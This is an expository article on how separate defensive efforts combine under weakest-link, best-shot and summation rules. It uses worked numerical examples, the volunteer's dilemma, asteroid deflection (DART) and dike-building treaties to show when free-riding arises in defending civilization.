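# Weakest-Link, Best-Shot and Summation Tasks in the Defense of Civilization

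## Public goods and the rules by which separate efforts combine

Weakest-link, best-shot and summation tasks are three kinds of shared defense that differ in how the separate efforts of many parties combine to protect them all. In a weakest-link task, the protection equals the smallest single contribution, as with a ring of dikes that lets in the sea at its lowest point. In a best-shot task, it equals the largest, as when one successful interception of an asteroid spares the whole planet. In a summation task, it equals the sum of all contributions, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Economists drew the distinction in the 1980s as part of the theory of public goods. When a threat faces civilization as a whole, the kind of task affects who will defend against it and who will leave the work to others.

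### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. National defense is the standard example. An army that keeps invaders out of a country protects every resident, including those who paid nothing, and one resident's safety does not reduce another's. Residents cannot opt out either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, people differ in how much security they want, but they all get whatever level the country has produced.

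Suppose two neighbors, Bob and Sally, are thinking of hiring a night guard for the lane they share. The guard costs 150, and each of them would pay up to 100 for a guarded lane, so the guard is worth 200 to them together and they ought to hire one. (The figures come from the encyclopedia's example of a radio station.) If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains the full 100, because the guard cannot watch the lane for Bob without watching it for her. Bob therefore does better by refusing to pay, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 25 by paying too and 100 by refusing. If she refuses, he loses 50 by paying and nothing by refusing. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the lane goes unguarded.

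Free-riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Here, the only equilibrium is the one in which both Bob and Sally refuse. A Nash equilibrium is a prediction of where self-interested parties will settle, and it can be bad for all of them, as it is for Bob and Sally.

Bob and Sally's case is extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes two forms of the problem. Either nobody produces the good, or some people produce it inefficiently while others ride along. Bob and Sally end up in the first form, where nobody rides free because there is no guard. Large public defenses probably suffer more often from the second, in which some army or disease surveillance exists but falls short of what everyone together would want. The guard is also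 an all-or-nothing purchase, whereas most defenses come in degrees, so measuring a group's protection requires a rule for combining many separate contributions into a single amount.

### Hirshleifer's island

Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ stand for the contributions of n parties, and X for the total protection that everyone gets. The aggregation rule turns the x's into X (economists also call it the "aggregation technology" or "social composition function"). Economists had traditionally assumed that this rule was addition. In a 1983 article in *Public Choice*, Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that addition was only one of several rules of practical importance.

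His example was Anarchia, a low-lying island at risk of flooding from the sea. Each inhabitant owns a piece of the coast and decides how high a dike to build there. The blog post *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) describes four owners, Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn. If Carl builds a low dike, Andy's land floods however high Andy has built, because the water comes in over Carl's stretch and covers the whole island. The total height of the dikes therefore doesn't measure how well the island is protected. Dikes of 3, 3, 3 and 1 meters add up to 10, and four dikes of 2 meters add up to only 8, but a 1.5-meter surge floods the first island and not the second.

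Hirshleifer set a third rule at the opposite end, for situations in which there is one prize of overwhelming importance and any member's effort might secure it for everybody. The three rules are:

- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)

Contributions of 3, 2 and 1 give X = 6 under summation, X = 1 under the weakest-link rule and X = 3 under the best-shot rule.

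Under the weakest-link rule, an owner on Anarchia who skimps on his dike floods his own land along with everyone else's. As Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt explain, a person cannot free-ride in such a game and so has an incentive to contribute an efficient amount. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary provision falls short by much less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule than under summation. He also used the idea to explain the old observation that disasters bring out unusual unselfishness. In a disaster, he argued, the weakest-link rule can apply to a whole community because its survival may depend on each person doing his duty. That is an interpretation of the historical record, and it leaves open whether owners who could all build high dikes will trust one another to do it.

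Two years later Hirshleifer (1985) published a short correction, *From weakest-link to best-shot*. One of his original diagrams had shown the owners' preferences as ordinary curves, but they must be straight lines. If Andy's dike is lower than that of the other owner, Babs, only its height matters to him, and extra height from her leaves him exactly as well off as before. So Andy matches Babs's height up to a limit, where another meter would cost him more than it is worth to him. Babs does the same up to her own limit. In the corrected diagram Hirshleifer placed the equilibrium at the lower of the two limits. The efficient height, when the cost of another meter is the same for both, lies somewhere between them. So even in his own favorable case, owners who want different amounts of safety end up with a dike that is too low.

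The same correction contains a formula that covers both summation and the weakest-link rule. It is a weighted sum in which each contribution's weight depends on its rank from smallest to largest. The formula reduces to summation when every weight is 1, and to the weakest-link rule when the smallest contribution has weight 1 and all others have weight 0. Weights that decrease from the smallest contribution to the largest give intermediate cases.

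Michael Brooks, an economist at the University of Tasmania, pointed out that an islander on Anarchia could build a dike around the whole of his own land, including the inland side. His paper *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* works this out for a square island that two owners split down the middle. Each owner's sea frontage equals two sides of the square, and a complete ring around his half equals three. An owner who builds 50 percent more dike is therefore safe whatever his neighbor does, and the two no longer share a single X. The neighbor still gains something, since he can use the inner dike as part of his own ring. Geography can break up the single X too. *Flooding and the weak link game* also describes a valley stream in which each owner must clear the debris from his own stretch. A blockage there floods the land upstream but not the land downstream.

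Brooks is right about the example, but the weakest-link rule still holds wherever an inner dike is impossible or too expensive. For any supposed weakest-link threat, it is therefore sensible to ask whether a careful party can wall itself off from a careless one.

### Varian's model of a shared defense

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the Berkeley economist Hal Varian illustrates all three rules with city walls. In the first case, one wall defends a city, and its strength depends on the summed work of all the builders. In the second, the wall varies in height, and the city's safety depends on the lowest point. In the third, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters. Varian adds that many systems mix these cases.

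His real subject was computers, where teams of programmers and administrators create systems whose reliability depends on the effort that each of them puts in. Earlier work on military alliances had stressed differences in national income. Varian thought that costs, benefits and the probability of failure mattered more in his setting, and he built the model out of those. Each defender i chooses an effort xᵢ, and each unit of it costs the defender cᵢ. The efforts combine, by one of the three rules, into X. The defense then holds with probability P(X), and if it holds, defender i receives a value vᵢ. The expected payoff of defender i is

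P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ

and the payoff of society as a whole is

P(X)·(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) − (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ).

Varian assumes that P rises with X and is concave, so each further unit of protection raises the chance of success by less than the one before.

The conflict between private and common interest lies in the first term of each expression. A defender bears the whole cost of an extra unit of effort but counts only his own share of the benefit. Suppose three defenders each value success at 1, and one of them could raise the chance of success by ten percentage points at a cost of 0.2. He declines because the improvement is worth only 0.1 to him, although it is worth 0.3 to the three together and would have left them better off. The loss from this gap depends on the aggregation rule.

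In its basic form, the model assumes that the defenders choose simultaneously, that each cares only about his own expected payoff, and that the threat does not react to them (Varian adds a deliberate attacker near the end of his paper). It also assigns success a finite value, which is natural for a computer network but more debatable for the survival of a civilization. Still, it separates how much each party has at stake from how easily each party can help, two quantities that discussions of defense often conflate.

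A small numerical case will make it easier to compare the rules. Let

P(X) = 1 − e^(−X).

The defense is certain to fail at X = 0. It holds with probability 0.63 at X = 1, 0.86 at X = 2 and 0.95 at X = 3. Each further unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk of failure. Varian requires only that P be rising and concave, so the exponential form is chosen for convenience.

There are three defenders, A, B and C, and each values success at 1. They differ in what a unit of effort costs them:

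| Defender | Value of success (v) | Cost per unit of effort (c) | Benefit-cost ratio (v/c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

Equal stakes and unequal costs seem a fair first approximation for a threat that would ruin everyone, since the parties probably differ less in what they would lose than in the money and skill they can contribute. For example, if X is 1 and B has contributed one unit of effort, B receives 0.63 − 0.10 = 0.53. The kinds of task differ only in the rule for computing X.

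### Series and parallel systems

Engineers call a system "series" if every part must work, as in a weakest-link task, and "parallel" if one working part is enough, as in a best-shot task.

*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* opens with the examples of computer networks, power grids and oil pipelines, where the failure of any one component may disable the whole. These systems do not fit the weakest-link rule exactly, because engineers usually work with probabilities of failure. If three parts in series each work 90% of the time, independently, all three work only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is worse than the weakest part alone. Three such parts in parallel do better than the best of them, since all three fail only once in a thousand times.

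Suppose that each of the three defenders runs a separate barrier that fails with probability e^(−x), where x is that defender's effort, and that the failures are independent. All three barriers then fail together with probability e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂) × e^(−x₃) = e^(−(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)). This probability depends only on total effort, so independent backups behave like a summation task. The pure best-shot rule fits backups that add nothing to the strongest barrier, because whatever defeats the strongest defeats the others too.

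### Defense on the scale of a civilization

The word "civilizational" has no fixed technical meaning, but a defense task can reasonably be called civilizational if failure would do grave and lasting harm to societies everywhere, not only to one city or nation. The asteroid that exploded over Siberia in 1908 was about 60 meters across, and according to Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), the losses would have been catastrophic if it had come down over a major city. That would have been a national disaster, while an object large enough to ruin harvests around the world would be a civilizational one, and the spacecraft that deflected it would be a public good for all of humanity.

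The usual remedy for free-riding is taxation, which is not available at the global scale. Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill both argued that the state should supply works that benefit everyone but would not repay a private builder, and Mill's case for lighthouses rested on a compulsory levy. Bob and Sally's town can tax them both and hire the guard. No world government can tax nations for an asteroid interceptor, so contributions among states are largely voluntary, as in the models of Hirshleifer and Varian.

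Threats to civilization fall under all three rules. Stopping an asteroid is a best-shot task, because one interception is enough. Cutting emissions is a summation task, and according to *Econ Focus*, no country's cuts are enough if others keep polluting. The blog Experimental History gives nuclear proliferation as a weakest-link example. France could lock up its warheads even more tightly, but the real danger is a single rogue state.

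Any of these tasks can fall to one defender or to many. A single guardian is one defender, either a human institution or an AI system, that carries out a defense task for everyone. A plural shield is many separate defenders whose protection overlaps. The four owners on Anarchia are not a plural shield, because each guards a different quarter of the coast with no second dike behind the first. Their defense would become a plural shield if other people maintained a second ring of dikes farther inland. A single guardian can emerge without anyone choosing it, when everyone else free-rides on the party that cares most or can do the work at the lowest cost.

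## Best-shot tasks, where one capable defender is enough

Suppose that A, B and C, the three defenders in the earlier numerical case, face a best-shot task. Their unit costs are still 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, but X is now the largest of their three efforts. In equilibrium only one of them makes any effort, because anyone whose effort is not the largest could stop without losing protection.

### Two possible providers

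A defender who expects no help adds effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. The chance of success rises with effort X at the rate e^(−X), so a defender with unit cost c stops where e^(−X) = c, or X = ln(1/c). The remaining risk of failure is then c. The table gives the outcome for each possible sole provider.

| Sole provider | Effort | Protection | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Payoff to C | Equilibrium? |
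| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.00 | 95% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | 2.30 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 | Yes |
| C | 1.39 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | No |

When B provides the defense, A could raise protection from 90% to 95%, but it would have to build its own defense from scratch, spending 0.15 to gain 0.05. So A, the lowest-cost defender, rationally stays out, and the group faces twice the risk it would if A defended it. C would not remain the sole defender, because A gets 0.75 when C does the job and could get 0.80 by doing it itself. A will leave the work to any rival whose unit cost is below about 0.20.

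Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to summation and concludes that the only contributor will be the defender with the highest benefit-cost ratio, which here is A. He is right that only one defender will contribute, but his reason for expecting it to be A assumes that A can add to B's contribution. Under summation, if B has put in 2.30, A can add 0.69 at a cost of about 0.035 and gain 0.05, so B does not remain the sole provider. In a best-shot task, A's 0.69 would have no effect because only the largest contribution counts, and B's is 2.30.

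Cornes and Hartley (2007) work out the general case in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*. Each party has a level of protection at which it would be content to let somebody else provide. They call a party "potentially active" if the level it would provide alone is enough to keep everyone else content, and they prove that there is one equilibrium for each potentially active party. In the example, A is the hardest to content because it requires 80%. B would provide 90% alone, which is enough, but C would provide only 75%. Varian's claim therefore holds when one party is far ahead of the rest. If B's unit cost were 0.21 instead of 0.10, A would be the only possible provider.

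The result can also hold in better-shot tasks, where the largest contribution counts most but the others still count a little. Cornes and Hartley show, for one common family of preferences and aggregation rules, that once the rule is close enough to best-shot, the equilibria are the same as in the pure case, except when there are ties.

Even A provides too little. Another unit of A's effort is worth three times as much to the group of three as to A alone, so the best plan has A continue until 3e^(−X) = 0.05. That gives X = 4.09 and a 1.7% risk of failure, against 5% if A provides in its own interest and 10% if B does. With n equal stakes and this form of P, a lone provider acting for itself always leaves n times the risk that the group would choose.

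### The volunteer's dilemma

Because there are two equilibria, A and B can each hope that the other will do the defending. If both act on that hope, neither defends. The sociologist Diekmann (1985) reduced this situation to a yes-or-no choice in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n identical parties either does the job at cost c or refuses. If at least one does it, everybody receives v, which is larger than c. If all refuse, everybody gets nothing.

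There are n equilibria with exactly one volunteer, one for each party. As Diekmann (1993) notes, the parties usually cannot reach any of them without coordination, since identical parties have no way to tell whose turn it is. The remaining symmetric equilibrium is a "mixed" one, in which each party refuses with the same probability q. For the parties to be willing to randomize, acting and refusing must pay equally well. Acting yields v − c for certain. Refusing yields v unless all n − 1 others refuse too, so it is worth v(1 − q^(n−1)). Setting the two equal gives

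q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1)),

and the chance that all n refuse is

qⁿ = (c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

If the job costs each party a fifth of what it is worth to that party, the numbers are:

| Parties able to act | Chance that a given party refuses | Chance that nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% |

So adding capable defenders makes it more likely that no one defends. The group also wastes effort, because on average about 1.6 parties volunteer for a job that needs one. Each party's expected payoff is v − c, the same as if it did the job itself, so it gains nothing from the presence of others who could do it.

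How worrying this is depends on c/v. As n grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches c/v, which may be tiny for a threat to survival. If c/v is 0.001, ten parties all refuse only about once in two thousand cases. The dilemma is probably more serious when each party separately sees the threat as moderate or doubtful.

It also weakens when the parties differ. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) let costs vary across the group in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*. As the group grows, the chance of success may rise or fall, but welfare per head always rises. In the limit, everyone does as well as a lone party with the lowest possible cost would. Some people also like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) found in *Let Me, or Let George?* that between 15% and 36% of subjects in an experiment behaved that way. It is much less clear whether a similar minority exists among governments.

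### Waiting for someone else to go first

In Diekmann's model, parties choose once, without seeing one another's choices, but states facing a slow threat can wait to see whether another state acts. In *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) modeled the provision of a public good as a waiting game in which each party knows its own cost but not the costs of the others. In their equilibrium, parties with higher costs wait longer, so the party with the lowest cost provides the good, but the group loses time before it acts.

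That is one equilibrium among many. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, show that if the game can go on forever, there is an equilibrium in which any given party volunteers immediately and everyone else waits. They then give the parties finite horizons and let everyone know everyone's costs, and almost all of the ambiguity disappears. For each party there is a last date at which the job is still worth doing. With benefit-cost ratio B, discount rate r and horizon T, it is

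T − (1/r)·ln(B/(B − 1)).

Suppose three parties have ratios of 20, 10 and 4, a horizon of 30 years and a discount rate of 5% a year. The job stops being worthwhile for them about 1.0, 2.1 and 5.8 years before the end, respectively. Between about 2.1 and 1.0 years before the end, the party with the ratio of 20 acts because it knows that no one else will. The others can foresee this, so they wait for it as that period approaches. The strongest party can foresee their waiting, so it gains nothing by delay. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point back to the present, so the strongest party volunteers at once. This is another way to reach Varian's prediction, at least when the parties are equally patient and have equally long horizons.

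The argument makes the strong assumption that the parties know one another's costs and trust one another's reasoning decades ahead. It also assumes that people suffer while they wait, as when nobody gets up for a crying baby, but an asteroid does no harm until it arrives. The pressure to act early must therefore come from the shrinking odds of success, which are easier to dispute than present suffering.

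A deadline can discourage volunteering. *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath 2011) models two parties who each wait for the other to volunteer, with a lottery picking one of them if neither has done so by a fixed time. A party that holds out until the lottery expects to bear half the cost of the job. Close to the deadline, nobody volunteers, because the remaining wait costs less than the half it might save. Morath's main result is that a party may prefer not to learn its own cost of doing the job, because others who see that it has investigated may wait in the hope that its cost is low. He mentions that this could happen when governments commission expert estimates. It would be a bad incentive for planetary defense, where feasibility studies are most of the preparation, though the United States did the opposite and tested its method in public.

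### Asteroid deflection

On September 26, 2022, NASA flew DART (the Double Asteroid Redirection Test), a spacecraft of a little under 600 kilograms, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. The pair was a convenient target because astronomers could time Dimorphos's orbit from the ground. The impact shortened that orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success.

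Much of the push came from debris that flew backward off the surface. The mission's scientists estimated the total push at about 3.6 times what the spacecraft alone would have delivered, with a range from 2.2 to 4.9. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how dense Dimorphos was. In October 2024 the European Space Agency launched a follow-up mission, Hera, to measure the asteroid's mass and survey the damage. It is due to arrive in late 2026.

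One such hit would not stop every asteroid. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimeters per second. Over ten years, that adds up to about 850 kilometers of drift, or perhaps three times as much once the change in the orbit is counted. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometers, so by this rough estimate, deflecting a similar asteroid headed for the middle of the Earth would take about 25 years of warning. With less time, the defender would have to send a heavier spacecraft or several of them. The effects of several impacts add up, but the asteroid misses the Earth only if the total is large enough, so this best-shot task contains a threshold task. One capable space program could still do the whole job alone.

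Few parties could attempt to deflect an asteroid, and only the United States has tried. Japan's Hayabusa2 probe fired a projectile into the asteroid Ryugu in 2019, China has announced a deflection test, and Europe, India and Russia have launched probes beyond the Earth's orbit. DART cost roughly $325 million, about a dollar per American, and the United States paid nearly all of it. European governments are paying for Hera, and everyone else gets the results free. This is roughly what the theory predicts when one party has a large stake and a low cost, although paying for a test is a much smaller commitment than paying for a rescue.

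The most capable defender does not always have the most at stake. Early in 2025, astronomers briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 meters across, a chance of around 3% of hitting the Earth in 2032. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, so the United States, which has the most experience of deflecting asteroids, was not among the countries most exposed. Further observations showed that the asteroid posed no significant threat. (Finding and tracking asteroids is a separate task, in which observations add up.) If the threat had remained, the question would have been whether the United States valued success highly enough to pay for a deflection.

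A push that is too weak can also move the point of impact from one country to another, so states might care a great deal about who does the pushing. Bilodeau and Slivinski allow for such preferences and find that they make no difference if each party would rather have any of the others do the job than do it itself. If that condition fails, the waiting game ends, and a party may step forward simply to keep a rival from doing so. A mission with a nuclear explosive, which might be the only option at short notice, seems especially likely to provoke this.

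Whether a second deflection program is worth funding depends on how reliable the first one is and whether the money is spent before or after a threat is found. Suppose an asteroid on a collision course would do $1 trillion of damage, and each of two independent missions would succeed 90% of the time. The second mission cuts the risk of failure from 10% to 1%, which is worth $90 billion, far more than any likely launch cost. If instead no threat is known, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that an asteroid will need deflecting, the same reduction in risk is worth $9 million a year, too little to run a full second program. These figures are invented, and they would be different for an object that could end civilization. But they suggest duplicating launches generously once a threat is known, and duplicating standing programs only as much as needed to make those launches possible in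 time.

### One sure shot and many uncertain tries

"Best-shot" covers two situations that call for different policies. In one, somebody knows how to do the job, so the world needs only one competent actor to do it, and a second effort adds nothing. The other is a search, such as for a cure, in which each try may fail. Hirshleifer's wording, about a prize that any member's effort might secure, fits the search better.

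Suppose that 20 laboratories could each look for a cure, that each try succeeds with probability 0.1 independently of the others, and that k laboratories try. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9ᵏ,

which is 10% for one laboratory, 65% for ten and 88% for all twenty. Like the independent barriers described earlier, these tries combine much as contributions do under summation. Picking the single best laboratory and sending the others home would be a serious mistake.

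Free-riding also takes a different form here, because some laboratories will search for a cure, but too few. Suppose a cure is worth 1 to each laboratory and a try costs 0.05. An additional try when k − 1 others are under way raises the chance of a cure by 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1). That is worth 0.053 to a seventh laboratory and 0.048 to an eighth, so seven try and the chance of a cure is 52%. For the twenty laboratories together, even the last try is worth about 0.27, more than five times its cost, so all of them should try.

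This calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If all twenty laboratories work from one theory of the disease, and there is an even chance that the theory is wrong, adding more laboratories cannot raise the chance of a cure above 50%. Funding four weak ideas may therefore give a better chance of a cure than funding the strongest one four times.

Before 2022, there was a case for trying several methods of asteroid deflection because nobody had deliberately changed an asteroid's motion. DART weakened that case by showing that one method can work, though it has worked on only one asteroid. Economists sometimes also class missile defense as a best-shot task, but it is harder to classify because an adversary can adapt to the defense.

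### Naming a provider, paying it and keeping a backup

When the method is known, the simplest remedy is to name the provider in advance. Such an agreement is largely self-enforcing. If everyone expects A to act, A does better by acting than by leaving the task undone, and nobody else gains by joining in. Diekmann likewise found that the dilemma has a definite rational answer only when the parties can communicate freely. But the agreement has to name a party that is potentially active. Naming C would not work, because A would step in. Naming B would work, even though B is the worse choice.

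The order in which parties commit also matters. Without C, if A can commit first, it will stay out and B will provide 90%. If B commits first, it will stay out and A will provide 95%. Varian advises having the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio commit first, whereas the usual practice is to start by asking the leading power what it intends to do.

Naming A as the defender still leaves protection at 95%. Raising it to 98.3% would cost A another 0.055 but benefit A by only 0.033, so A needs at least 0.022 from the others. B and C would also gain 0.033 each, so if each pays 0.02 on condition that A does the extra work, all three are better off. If they instead paid two thirds of A's total cost, A would also choose 98.3%, but B and C would each be worse off than if they had paid nothing and relied on A's 95%. It is therefore easier to agree on a fund for additional protection than on a general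 sharing of costs.

Liability can have the same effect. Varian proposes that if the defense fails, the party with the lowest cost should pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. A fine of 2 on A would lead it to choose 98.3%. It would also remove the equilibrium in which B provides, because A would no longer accept 90%. No court could collect such a fine from a state, and after a civilizational failure there might be nobody to collect it. A reward of 2 for success gives A the same incentive without a court, but the others would have to give up all of their benefit to fund it.

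Cornes and Hartley find that a transfer can also settle who acts. In their example, two parties each have an income of 8, and either could end up as the sole provider of the public good. The provider's payoff is 16 and the other's is 32. If the party that expects to provide gives 4 units of income to the other, the recipient becomes the only possible provider. The giver's payoff rises to 24, the recipient's rises to 36, and the amount of the public good rises from 4 to 6. By the same logic, a state that doubts its ability to deflect an asteroid might do better to support a stronger program abroad.

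Sharing costs only among those who volunteer is less reliable. In Weesie and Franzen's *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (1998), volunteers split the cost equally, but the good still becomes less likely to be provided as the group grows. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), each volunteer's cost falls exponentially as others join, so a job that costs one party 0.2 costs two parties 0.04 each. With v = 1, the chance that nobody acts is then about 0.2% with two parties and 0.1% with ten, compared with 4% and 17% in Diekmann's version. Such large savings are plausible for naval patrols, where each country can cover the water nearest to it, but less so for an asteroid mission, which is harder to divide.

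When a task recurs, parties who are patient enough can sustain any efficient sharing of the work by threatening to end cooperation for good once someone defaults, according to *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026). This might support a rota for developing vaccines against successive epidemics. It helps little against a threat that comes only once, because there is no later round in which to punish a party that didn't contribute.

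A backup can weaken the main provider's incentive to build a defense. If A knows that B has a finished defense of 2.30, A has no reason to build its own, and the group ends up with 90% protection and no backup. The agreement would have to commit A to its full effort first and pay B to stay ready, with B acting only if A's attempt fails. It would also have to pay for a design different from A's, since a copy of A's interceptor may miss for the same reason. No such agreement exists for asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum that space agencies formed in 2014 on the recommendation of a United Nations committee, can propose a mission, but it cannot order one or require anyone to pay for it.

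## Weakest-link tasks, where one gap defeats everyone

If A, B and C have to maintain a ring of dikes instead of deflecting an asteroid, they can no longer leave the work to one another. Each is responsible for its own stretch, and X is the smallest of the three efforts, so a defender who stops work loses its own protection along with everyone else's.

### A range of equilibria

Suppose all three have built to the same height. Nobody gains by building higher, because the water would still come in over the other two stretches. Building lower reduces X by the same amount, so a defender gains from it only if the last unit was worth less than it cost. Each defender will therefore match the others up to the effort it would choose as a sole provider, which is 3.00 for A, 2.30 for B and 1.39 for C. Every common level from 0 to 1.39 is a Nash equilibrium. Above 1.39, C cuts back to 1.39, and A and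 B then do the same.

| Common effort | Protection | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Payoff to C | Total | Equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 39% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.98 | Yes |
| 1.39 | 75% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 1.70 | Yes |
| 2.01 | 86.7% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 1.79 | No |

All three defenders prefer 1.39 to any lower equilibrium, so Varian thinks it natural to expect them to settle there. The defender with the lowest benefit-cost ratio then determines how safe everyone is. Adding a fourth defender with a unit cost of 0.40 would not affect a best-shot task, but here it would lower protection from 75% to 60%. Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they add members, since a larger group is likely to include someone with a higher cost.

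The best plan for the group continues past the best equilibrium. Another unit all the way around the ring costs 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.40 and is worth 3e^(−X) to the three members together, so they should continue until e^(−X) = 0.133, which gives the 86.7% protection in the last row of the table. When stakes are equal, the best equilibrium leaves a risk of failure equal to the highest unit cost, and the best plan leaves a risk equal to the average unit cost. The first risk is a little under twice the second here (0.25 to 0.133), while the ratio is three for a lone provider in the best-shot task. But C is worse off at 86.7% than at 75%, so it will not agree to the better plan unless someone pays it.

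### Equals who don't trust one another

If the defenders are identical, their highest and average costs are the same, and the gap disappears. Three copies of B would each accept 90% protection, which is also the best plan for the group. The benefit of another unit is three times as large for the group as for one member, but so is the cost, because all three have to build. Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical defenders, none of whom has a reason to free-ride.

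They can still end up with a very low dike. Suppose each defender has B's unit cost of 0.10 and builds to either 1 or 2.30. Building high costs an extra 0.13 and raises the chance of success by 0.27 only if everyone else builds high too, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all do is at least 49%. If the other n−1 defenders each build high independently with probability p, this requires p^(n−1) ≥ 0.49.

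| Number of defenders | How sure each must be of every other |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

In a group of 100, a defender who is 98% sure that each of the others will build high should still build low. The others can work this out too, which gives everyone even more reason to do so. This can happen even when no one is selfish or careless. In laboratory experiments, large groups playing such games tend to drift toward the lowest choices.

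One way to remove the mistrust is for defenders to build one after another, in view of the others. If A builds to 1.39 first, B knows that C will match that height because C gains by doing so. Varian finds that when defenders move in sequence, only the best of the simultaneous equilibria remains. Building in sequence does not raise C's limit.

### Shoring up

So far, each dike owner could build only on its own land. Suppose A can also build on the other two stretches, at its own unit cost of 0.05. Raising the whole ring by one unit then costs A 0.15. If A does all the work and counts only its own benefit, it builds until e^(−X) = 0.15, which gives X = 1.90 and 85% protection. B and C pay nothing, because they can count on A to fill any gap. If A also counted their benefit, it would build until 3e^(−X) = 0.15, and protection would be 95%.

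B and C are free-riding again. A does all the building and gets a payoff of 0.57, down from 0.68 when it could not build on its neighbors' land and all three built to 1.39. B and C get 0.85 each. The group as a whole is better off because A has the lowest building costs.

This assumes that B and C decide first and that A then supplies whatever is missing. If all three decide at once, there are also equilibria in which B maintains its own stretch and A maintains the other two, with protection between 85% and 90%. C contributes nothing in any of them, because A keeps protection above the level at which C would contribute. Alejandro Caparrós and Michael Finus write in a paper on treaties that gifts in kind basically turn a weakest-link task into a summation task.

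Parties can also shore up the weakest link by giving it money. In Varian's model, an unconditional gift of cash to C does not improve the dike, because C's limit depends only on its benefit-cost ratio. Simon Vicary (1990), in *Transfers and the weakest-link*, and later Vicary and Todd Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, used models in which a party's income affects how much protection it buys. A gift can then raise the lowest contribution, and if the parties differ enough in what they want, the giver may benefit too. Giving money makes more sense when the recipient can do the work more cheaply than the donor. Vicary and Sandler also examined gifts in kind, both in place of cash and in addition to it.

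In the example, A should give in kind, because a unit of dike on C's land costs A 0.05 and C 0.25. A vaccination campaign usually combines aid in kind with money. Rich countries can make vaccine cheaply, but local vaccinators cost less than foreign ones and speak the language, so it makes sense to ship the vaccine and pay the local vaccinators' wages.

### Treaties, and who pays the holdout

*Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) examines whether a treaty could do better than such informal help. In the model, each party first decides whether to join. The members then choose the contribution that is best for them jointly, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

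If members cannot pay one another, no treaty that raises protection is stable. To raise the minimum, a treaty must bind the party that wants the least protection, and that party would be better off without a treaty. If members can pay one another and the parties want different levels of protection, at least one stable treaty raises protection above the level without a treaty. Each member must receive at least what it would get by leaving, so a treaty can last only if its total payoff is at least the sum of these amounts.

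A treaty among A, B and C narrowly fails this test. It would produce 86.7% protection and a total payoff of 1.794. But A could get 0.738 by leaving B and C to their own treaty, B could get 0.660 by leaving A and C to theirs, and C could get 0.403 by leaving, for a total of 1.802. This result depends on the numbers used here, since Caparrós and Finus find that a treaty of all parties can be stable for some patterns of costs and benefits. A treaty between A and C alone passes. It gives 85% protection and leaves about 0.05 to share after each has received what it could get by leaving.

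B gains 0.05 from that treaty without signing it. It still has to build its own dike up to the new height, but it pays nothing toward C's. A treaty between B and C would also be stable, with 82.5% protection and A as the outsider. A and B would each prefer the other to make the deal with C, but would rather make it themselves than have no deal, so they face the volunteer's dilemma again. Building the dikes is a weakest-link task, but paying the reluctant party is close to a best-shot task, and the two have opposite free-riding problems.

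### How smallpox ended

Eradicating a disease is the standard real example of a weakest-link task, because a virus that survives in one place can travel back to all the others. It fits the rule only in part, since a country that vaccinates its own children is protected against neighbors that don't, much as Brooks's islander is when he builds an inner dike. But no country can safely stop vaccinating until the last one clears its last case, and then all of them can.

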